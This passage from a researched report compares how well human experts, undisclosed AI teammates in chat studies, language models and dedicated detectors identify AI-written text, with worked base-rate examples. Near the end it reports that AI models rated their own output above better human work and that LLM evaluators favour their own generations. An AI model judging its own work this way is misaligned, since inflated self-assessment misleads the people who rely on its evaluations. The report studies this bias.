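However, seeds can alter the behaviour they measure, because they make targets more common. In a simulated breast-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants found a larger share of the targets when researchers inserted extra ones. But the false-alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and participants did not get better at telling targets from non-targets. With that false-alarm rate, reviewers of the 10,000 items would flag 1,980 human texts. An organisation that reported only the hit rate would wrongly think its reviewers had improved.

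The seeds must also resemble the AI text that reviewers receive. One of Russell and colleagues' experts recognised most articles by GPT-4o but few by o1-pro. An editor who kept using GPT-4o articles as seeds would not have discovered that the expert missed most of the o1-pro articles.

Seeding measures reviewers' accuracy much better than it measures a small amount of AI text. The experts flag 4.2% of the 10,000 items. With the earlier correction, that gives an estimate of 1% AI text if F is 3.3%, but zero if F is 4.2%. Even 1,000 seeded human texts would measure F only to within about 1.1 percentage points, so the true amount could be anywhere from zero to about twice the 1% estimate.

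### AI teammates

Moderators and survey researchers often need to know whether a person or a program took part in a conversation. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, a 2026 study, tested whether people can tell the difference, using 786 participants in three-member teams. Some teams were all human, while others included one or two AI agents. Each team had ten minutes to discuss by text a winter survival exercise, a moral dilemma about a self-driving car or the plot of a film. The researchers did not tell participants that a teammate might be an AI. Afterwards, each participant judged both teammates.

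| Teammate | Called AI | Called human | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (685 judgments) | 31.7% | 52.3% | 16.1% |
| Human (887 judgments) | 27.6% | 55.8% | 16.6% |

The hit rate of 31.7% and the false-alarm rate of 27.6% give a d′ of 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.26. Even at the top of that range, an unbiased judge would be right only about 55% of the time on an even mix of human and AI text. Both rates count "not sure" as not saying "AI". Excluding those answers raises the rates to 38% and 33% but leaves d′ at 0.12.

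The conversations contained far more evidence than people used. A statistical model that analysed the teammates' language and timing correctly identified the AI in 95% of the teams with one AI and two humans, compared with 33% by guessing. One of its best clues was that the agents used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of". People were less likely to suspect teammates whose wording was conversational, although such wording was a strong sign of AI. They also suspected teammates who replied quickly, but speed was not a reliable clue within mixed teams.

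The researchers conclude that nearly everyone was equally poor at the task, because individual d′ values clustered around zero and were unrelated to knowledge of AI. But each participant judged only two teammates, which is too few to tell skill from luck, so the study could easily have missed a skilled minority like Russell and colleagues' experts. Participants also had no reason to look for signs of AI during the discussion. In the small chatbot study from Ramos's review, people who expected that they might encounter a chatbot did much better.

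Participants' trust depended more on how a teammate behaved than on whether it was a machine. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.57 for supportive agents, 5.47 for human teammates and 4.87 for agents that tended to disagree. Judging how trustworthy a teammate seems would therefore be a poor way to screen for AI.

### Can a model replace the human judge?

Laubrock's study, published on 19 November 2026, is a reason for caution about replacing human readers with language models, even though a model can read 10,000 items quickly and cheaply. The study compared what language models represent about a text's authorship with the answers they produce when asked about it.

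Laubrock used six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each had a base version, trained to predict text, and a post-trained version, which developers had turned into an assistant. The texts were German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, with human and AI examples of each. Laubrock recorded each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, and trained a simple classifier called a probe to distinguish human from AI text using only these numbers. Separately, Laubrock asked the model whether a human or an AI had written the text and compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers.

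| Texts | Median d′ of probes | d′ of base models' answers | d′ of post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the answers were often near or below chance. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, so the evidence was not obscure. It did differ between genres, and a probe trained on the newspaper segments tended to swap the two labels on the chat messages.

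Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The drop was 0.29 when averaged over three wordings of the prompt. It did not occur everywhere, and one model became better at judging the chat messages. For some models, the developers had published versions from between the stages of training. In most of these models, the drop came during training to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences, so the rating biases described earlier are unlikely to be its main cause.

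To locate the change, Laubrock took two of the six models and copied activations between the two versions of each. From the middle layers onwards, copying the activations for the text itself made no difference. Copying those for the question and answer cue after the text transferred much or all of the change. In one model, the activations for the text also contributed in the lower layers. Post-training had apparently changed mainly how the models turned their representations into an answer.

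The same training could improve a different judgment. Laubrock asked models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Learning from example answers raised one model's d′ on this task from −0.14 to 3.42 when the statement came before the question. It lowered the model's d′ for judging the authorship of textbook summaries from −0.12 to −0.50. The model's training data contained thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but Laubrock found none to judge whether AI had written a text. In models, too, the ability to notice falsehoods can develop separately from the ability to notice AI authorship.

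An organisation also can't reliably set a model's cut-off by telling it the base rate. When the stated share of AI texts rose from 20% to 80%, the odds of "AI" should have risen 16-fold. The base models multiplied them by only about 1.2 to 4, while five of the six post-trained models multiplied them by between about 40 and more than 50,000. These post-trained models also gave more extreme probabilities in general, so they favoured the base rate over the text by less than these factors suggest. Wording also mattered, as naming the human share first reduced one model's factor from about 42,000 to about 270.

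Laubrock's models are small, and larger ones may do better. In most conditions, a model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts, so the d′ values describe how well its probabilities ranked the texts. The answers themselves were even less useful.

A program built for detection is a better candidate than a general chatbot. At the rates used earlier for a good detector, it would catch 99 of the 100 AI texts and flag about ten human ones. But such rates do not hold for every kind of text. Laubrock also tried EditLens, a detector trained on English. Its AUC (.50 would be guessing) was .99 for the German textbook summaries, .73 for the newspaper segments and .57 for the chat messages, where people had reached .82. An organisation that replaces its reviewers with a program should seed the program's workload too.

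Hong (November 2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees on Epoch AI's own tasks, and that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model's approval of its own work is therefore weak evidence that the work is good.

Researchers have to separate such a preference from a real difference in quality. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* tested GPT-4 and two weaker models. It divided a model's score for another source's summary by the sum of that score and the model's score for its own summary, so 0.5 would mean no preference. If GPT-4 gave the other summary 2 and its own 3, the result was 2/5, or 0.4. This figure alone cannot show bias, because GPT-4's summary might be better. Epoch AI's result is stronger evidence of bias because the human work that the models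 rejected was better.

A model may not need to identify its own text to favour it. In Laubrock's pilot test, GPT-5.4 classified at most 7% of its own chat messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Their own style may still have been familiar to them, but the pilot did not measure which messages they preferred.

### Alternatives to noticing

Provenance records, such as saved drafts or a document's editing history, are evidence of how someone produced a text. They are most useful for clearing honest writers. Suppose that 80% of the 9,900 human texts come with a convincing record and none of the AI texts do. The experts then need to judge only the other 1,980 human texts and the 100 AI texts. They would still catch 93 AI texts, but with about 65 false alarms instead of 327, so 59% of their flags would be right instead of 22%. Records would help less if some AI texts had convincing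 ones too. A missing record proves little, since many honest writers never save their drafts.

Disclosure duties give the job of identifying AI text to writers, who know whether they used AI. If writers disclosed AI use only as often as the American newspapers did, about three or four of the 100 AI texts would carry a disclosure. A duty to disclose would probably raise that number, but the organisation couldn't measure compliance without an independent way to find undisclosed AI text. Writers who comply also risk the loss of trust described earlier.

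An editor can verify quotations and figures, a programmer can test code, and a peer reviewer can rerun an analysis without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it. Organisations can measure how well these checks work by planting known errors instead of known AI texts. In the example of 1,000 newspaper articles, a fact-checker who checked every article and found 80% of errors would stop about 66 of the 82 faulty ones, compared with 37 for the editor who recognised AI text perfectly. Checking every article may cost more than the newspaper can afford, so it could check articles from less reliable sources more often, and check a small random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors it still misses.

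For other purposes, correct content is not enough. A survey researcher wants the participant's own opinion, so a chatbot's answer is a false record of it, even if the answer is sensible. An examiner needs to know what a student can do, which a supervised exam or a conversation about the essay measures more directly than a guess about who wrote it.
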